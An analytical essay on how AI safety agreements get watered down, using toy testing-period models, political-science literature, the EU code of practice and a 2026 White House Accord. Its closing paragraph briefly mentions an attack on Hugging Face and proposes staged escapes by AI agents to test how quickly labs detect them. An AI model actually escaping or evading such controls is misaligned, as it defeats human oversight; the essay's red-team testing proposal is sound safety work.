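The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its program, which employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspectors. The largest AI data centres are harder to hide than bioweapons laboratories, but their purpose is harder to observe than their size.

Whether governments are tempted to cheat also depends on what they think they would gain. Keep the Future Human argues that states racing to AGI wrongly assume they could control it. A government that thought it had a 90 percent chance of controlling a secretly built AGI might consider breaking the ban worthwhile, but one that put the chance at 10 percent would have good reason to obey the ban even without inspectors.

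A ban can also cover only some advanced AI. Governments could prohibit fully automated AI research, for example, and leave companies free to compete on coding assistants and medical models. This would preserve most of today's products and the competition between them, but governments would have to decide how much human involvement makes research lawful. A project like MAGIC could carry out the banned work under supervision, though its members would again face the problems of concentrated power and shared mistakes.

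## Reaching agreement without emptying it

A ban, a common speed limit or a joint project needs several companies or governments to agree, and each can ask for changes in return for signing. Dilution is the content a proposal loses as its supporters weaken it to win more signatures, and it depends a lot on how many parties have to sign.

### One week or four

Suppose five developers are negotiating a minimum testing period for new models. They would prefer 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 weeks, and none will sign anything stricter than it prefers. If all five have to sign, the minimum is one week. If a majority vote binds everyone, the minimum is four weeks, because three developers prefer four weeks to anything shorter and three prefer it to anything longer. If the three strictest formed a club instead, they would also settle on four weeks, but the other two would be free to do no testing.

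To compare the results, suppose that each developer's model starts with 100 dangerous faults and that each week of testing finds half of those that remain.

| Arrangement | Weeks of testing by each developer | Total weeks | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has to sign | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 250 |
| A majority vote binds everyone | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20 | 31 |
| Club of three, and the others don't test | 0, 0, 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 219 |
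| Club of three, and the others test for as long as they prefer | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4 | 15 | 94 |
| Each developer commits to the period it prefers | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 21 | 83 |

The majority vote gives the best outcome, but the two most lenient developers can foresee the result and have no reason to agree to one. Usually only a legislature can impose such a vote. If those two evaded the rule and skipped testing, the outcome would be the same as with the club.

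The club does more than twice as much testing as the one-week rule, yet it may leave almost as many faults, because 200 of the 219 faults it leaves are in the two untested models. If the first week of testing found 80 percent of the faults, and each later week found 80 percent of the rest, the one-week rule would leave 100 faults and the club about 200. A weak rule for all developers can therefore be safer than a strong rule for some, if those outside the club are careless and a little testing finds a large share of the faults.

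### Broad and shallow, or narrow and deep

Political scientists worked on this problem long before AI developers did. In *The Politics of International Fisheries Management* (1980), Arild Underdal formulated the "law of the least ambitious program". If every important party has to agree, and each judges the measure only on its merits, they will do no more than the least enthusiastic party accepts, which here is the one-week rule.

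The condition about merits suggests paying the reluctant developer to agree. Suppose each week beyond its preferred period costs a developer $100 million. A two-week minimum would then cost the most lenient developer $100 million and the others nothing. If the other four each valued the extra week at $50 million, they could compensate it in full and still be $100 million better off in total. A court might treat such payments between competitors as part of a cartel, so a government would probably have to make them, for instance by paying for the tests.

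In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Scott Barrett writes that treaty negotiators must often choose between a narrow, deep agreement and a broad, shallow one, and neither is always better. An agreement that requires a lot attracts few members, because each country would rather let others do the work, while one that requires little can attract nearly everyone. Suppose the cost of testing rises with the square of its length, because rivals take more customers the longer a developer waits, and one week costs $10 million. Three developers testing for four weeks each would pay $480 million in total. Five developers splitting the same 12 weeks evenly would pay $288 million. The narrow agreement looks better when its few members cause most of the danger.

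A shallow agreement can also look more successful than it is. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue that states often keep their treaties because the treaties require little beyond what they would have done anyway. They measure an agreement's depth by how much it changes what its members would otherwise have done.

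If all five developers would have tested for a week without any rule, they would all comply with a one-week rule, but it would change nothing. Suppose instead that a four-week rule binds all five, but the two most lenient developers obey it for only half of their models and test the rest for one week. Compliance falls to 80 percent, but the average amount of testing more than triples. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom add that agreements that require larger changes in behavior need stronger enforcement, because members gain more by cheating.

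Michael Gilligan replied in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the choice between breadth and depth arises largely because every member in these models must adopt the same policy. If members can accept different depths, adding a reluctant one doesn't force the others to do less. The last row of the table shows an agreement of this kind, which produces 21 weeks of testing, one more than the majority vote.

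However, it leaves 83 faults instead of 31, and 75 of them belong to the two most lenient developers. Gilligan's solution suits problems such as pollution, where everyone's efforts add up and it matters little who makes them, but it is less suitable where one careless member can cause a catastrophe. The strictest developers may also be willing to test for six or eight weeks only if their rivals do the same.

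### When a compromise is worse than both plans

Four weeks is a sensible compromise between a two-week rule and a six-week rule, but a compromise between two different methods of control may provide no control at all.

Suppose one group of legislators wants to let developers release models freely but make them pay for all the damage the models cause. Another group wants an inspector to approve each model before release, and would protect the developers of approved models from lawsuits. Either plan could work. As a compromise, the legislators keep the protection from lawsuits but replace the inspection with a form that developers fill in themselves. Developers can then release models without an independent check and without having to pay for the damage they cause.

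California made a mistake of this kind in 1996, when its legislature unanimously passed an electricity reform that let wholesale prices move freely but froze the prices the big utilities charged their customers. Wholesale prices soared in 2000, partly because traders manipulated the market. The utilities had to sell electricity for less than they paid for it, while their customers had little reason to use less. The largest utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. Regulating both prices or freeing both would have avoided that particular problem.

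A group can also contradict itself without making any compromise. For example, the three members of a laboratory's board might all agree that they should delay a model if both it could help someone make a biological weapon and users can get around its safeguards.

| | Could the model help make a weapon? | Can users get around the safeguards? | Delay the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
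| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Even when each member of a group is consistent, the group can accept each of two reasons for a delay by majority vote and still reject the delay. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In the same way, negotiators who vote on a text clause by clause can agree on a preamble that describes a serious danger but not on any measures against it.

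Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that no voting rule can always give complete and consistent answers if it must accept any consistent set of individual views, treat all members equally and treat all questions alike. The last condition is the easiest to give up. The board can vote only on the two questions of fact and derive the decision from the answers, or vote only on the decision and publish no joint reasons.

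Whether the board votes on the separate questions or directly on the delay affects how often it makes mistakes. Suppose the model is dangerous and its safeguards are weak, and each member has a 70 percent chance of judging each question correctly, independently of the others. The board then delays the model 61 percent of the time if it votes on the questions, but only 49 percent of the time if it votes directly on the delay. If the model is dangerous but the safeguards are sound, the board delays it needlessly 17 percent of the time if it votes on the questions and 11 percent of the time if it votes directly. A board that is more worried about missing a danger than about causing a needless delay should therefore vote on the questions.

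### What consensus is good for

Seeking agreement can dilute a rule, but developers that accept it willingly are less likely to evade it, challenge it in court or lobby for its repeal. A rule that most of the industry supports is also more likely to survive a change of government.

Requiring consensus also helps catch errors. Suppose a proposed safety test has a serious flaw and each of five reviewers has an independent 20 percent chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one notices is 67 percent, but the chance that at least three notice, enough for a majority, is only 6 percent. If a majority can ignore a lone objector, it will usually adopt the flawed test.

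The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, tries to get this benefit without giving everyone a veto. David Clark, one of the internet's early architects, summarized its approach in 1992 as "rough consensus and running code". Pete Resnick explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014) that the group has to address every objection but doesn't have to satisfy everyone who objects. A hundred people in favour aren't enough if five opponents have found a flaw that nobody can answer, but a proposal can go ahead against many opponents if none of them has a sound technical objection.

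Under this rule, a developer that wanted one week of testing instead of four would have to explain what was wrong with the other three weeks, for example by showing that they only repeated earlier tests. If its only objection was the cost, the chair could record the objection and move on.

Rough consensus works less well outside engineering. A company that ignores an internet standard may find that its products don't work with anyone else's, so even companies that opposed the standard usually comply. But a developer that ignores a safety standard can still have a model that works well for its customers. Rough consensus also needs a chair whom participants trust to tell technical objections from commercial ones, which is often hard with safety rules.

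### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models in broad terms. A voluntary EU code of practice explains how to meet them. Independent experts wrote the code after hearing from nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaigners. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, two months after the deadline.

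The first draft listed six "systemic" risks that developers of the most capable models would have to assess: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The March draft kept only four as compulsory. It moved discrimination to a list of risks that developers could consider, and no longer treated automated AI research as a separate risk, but kept it among the capabilities to examine. The final code kept the four compulsory risks but partly reversed the March cuts by also requiring developers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

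The final code also requires outside evaluation of the most capable models, unless the developer shows that its model is at least as safe as one that has already passed the code's assessment, or searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. But Meta still has to obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it does. The experts therefore didn't have to choose between accepting Meta's terms and leaving it unregulated, which is probably a large part of why the code kept so much of its content. They still had reasons to compromise, since a code that nobody signed would have been useless.

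### The White House Accord

The American accord of 29 September 2026 came about differently. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg discussed AI regulation with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg then sent a draft to other executives, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped persuade them to join. The companies signed five days after the dinner.

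The Vietnamese article *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng* cites a Politico report that in August Zuckerberg opposed an independent regulator modelled on the one for American brokers. He also thinks each laboratory should set its own pace. One of the executives least interested in common limits therefore wrote the text of the White House agreement. He described the result as "an accord that the whole industry could come to", which nearly defines the least ambitious program.

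In about 300 words, the signatories describe four layers of control for each company:

- Internal controls that monitor models for dangerous capabilities and stop them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

Zuckerberg circulated his draft privately, so the accord is best compared with what other signatories had publicly asked for. Amodei had asked for three steps: outside evaluation, limits on progress and negotiations with China. The accord contains a weaker version of the first and nothing about the other two. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, reports that the companies committed to embedding outside experts in their development process. But the passage quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally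 Binding’ But Voluntary* mentions only a partnership with an auditor or evaluator, who might never work inside the company.

National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord creates no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The accord also doesn't say who the auditors will be or exactly what they must test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no single testing method. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company's controls work as intended even if the company designed them to do little. Gan notes that the companies don't have to publish the results either. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race because each developer still gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

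Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* judges the accord by the standard for American agreements on risky foreign investments, which by law must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Its author, who worked on such agreements, notes that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could prove a company had broken such a promise. The signatories' firmest commitment, and the only one that uses "will", is to meet regularly to set standards, which is also the part of the accord most likely to worry an antitrust lawyer.

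Compliance with the accord will probably be high. According to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies were already taking some of the steps it requires or had promised to. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would judge the accord by how much each company has to change. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised outside evaluators more access than the accord requires, so it changes little for them. It may change more for Meta and xAI, which the AI Safety Index graded lower.

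Although the text was this weak, not every company at the meeting signed it. Microsoft and Amazon didn't, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

The signatories have strengthened the accord slightly since then. CNA reports that on 3 December they agreed to set up the internal team and hire the outside auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these deadlines. The commitment on board committees is softer, since the companies say only that they "will aim" to have them meet by the end of January.

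The accord could also make a stronger rule harder to pass, and a shallow agreement is a useful first step only if further steps follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", but the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. A similar set of pledges in 2023 led to a binding measure, an executive order from President Biden, but Trump later overrode it.

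### Weakening and justified correction

A final text with fewer requirements than its first draft isn't necessarily worse. Suppose a draft requires eight weeks of testing and the final text requires four. If negotiators made the change because engineers showed that the last four weeks only repeated the first four, it is a correction that saves money without making any model more dangerous. If they made it because a developer threatened to walk out, it weakens the agreement.

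One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the negotiators would have made the change even if every party had been bound to sign. People can reasonably disagree about the answer, as they might about these changes and omissions.

| Change or omission | Why it could be a correction | Why it could be a weakening |
|---|---|---|
| The EU code dropped discrimination from its compulsory list | The AI Act defines systemic risks as specific to the most capable models, and weak models can discriminate too | A more capable model might do more harm because more people rely on it |
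| The EU code excuses some models from outside evaluation | Repeating an evaluation of a similar model wastes scarce experts | Small differences between models can matter, and the developer makes the case for similarity |
| The White House Accord sets no testing method | Methods go out of date quickly | Without a standard, no company can clearly fail |
| A US order of June 2026 asks for 30 days of voluntary government review instead of 90 | Thirty days may be enough for most models | Some dangerous behaviour may take longer to find |

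Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), the last case, quotes Politico's description of the order as a victory for the AI industry. The shorter period may still be long enough, since a company can benefit from a sensible change. A government that had tested both periods could show how many problems reviewers found after the thirtieth day.

The EU's experts made such judgments easier by publishing their drafts, so anyone could see what had changed and ask why. For the White House Accord, outsiders have only the final text and a few accounts of how the executives reached it.

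### Keeping the content

The five developers could all accept a one-week minimum and add optional tiers of four and eight weeks. If each chose the strictest tier it was willing to accept, they would test for 1, 1, 4, 4 and 8 weeks. That would leave 113 faults, less than half as many as the one-week rule alone. Buyers and insurers would need a reason to reward the higher tiers, or developers racing each other might all end up in the lowest.

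**Scheduled tightening.** The minimum testing period could start at one week and rise by a week every six months until it reached four, unless a majority voted to stop the increases. Only the two most lenient developers would ever vote to stop them, so the minimum would be four weeks after 18 months. Those two might still sign if they expected testing to become cheaper, or if they cared much more about their next few releases than about later ones.

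The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, shows that an agreement can become much stronger over time. In 1987 its members agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. By 1992 they had agreed that rich countries would stop producing them by 1996. If the members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind all members. AI is developing much faster than the chemical industry did, so an AI agreement would need a schedule in months rather than years.

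**Small clubs that grow.** The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, which gave them a reason to join, and every member of the United Nations eventually did. In the example, the club of three has a four-week rule, and a developer loses $100 million for each week beyond the period it prefers. Membership would have to be worth at least $200 million to the developer that prefers two weeks and $300 million to the developer that prefers one week. A government could provide some of that value by buying only from members, or by giving them cheap computing power for their tests. The club should admit any developer that meets its standard, but it shouldn't lower the standard to attract one.

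If the five developers publish what each of them wanted alongside the one-week minimum they agreed on, a legislator can see that three of them would have accepted four weeks. Otherwise, the legislator may think that the experts consider one week enough. This matters for the White House Accord because its signatories suggest turning it into law. A law that copied the text would be limited to what Zuckerberg, Huang and the others could all accept. Amodei could have attached a list of what he thought was missing.

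The UN's climate panel does something similar. Governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line, and in 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, a lead author, complained that they had cut most of a section on international cooperation. But they couldn't rewrite the full chapter it summarized, so readers could still read what the researchers had concluded.

Negotiators can test rival drafts of an agreement before merging them. When the American government needed a new encryption standard in 1997, it invited competing designs. Cryptographers around the world spent two years attacking the 15 candidates. In 2000 the government chose one of them, a Belgian design called Rijndael, rather than combine the most popular features of several. Combining them could have created a weakness that none of the designs had alone.

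Negotiators can test safety rules in a similar way. After the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI took six days to notice that something was wrong. Two laboratories could each follow a different draft for a month while outsiders staged harmless escapes by AI agents and recorded how many hours passed before anyone raised the alarm. If the negotiators then combined the drafts, they would have to test the combined version too, because a safeguard that worked in one draft may have depended on a part they left out.
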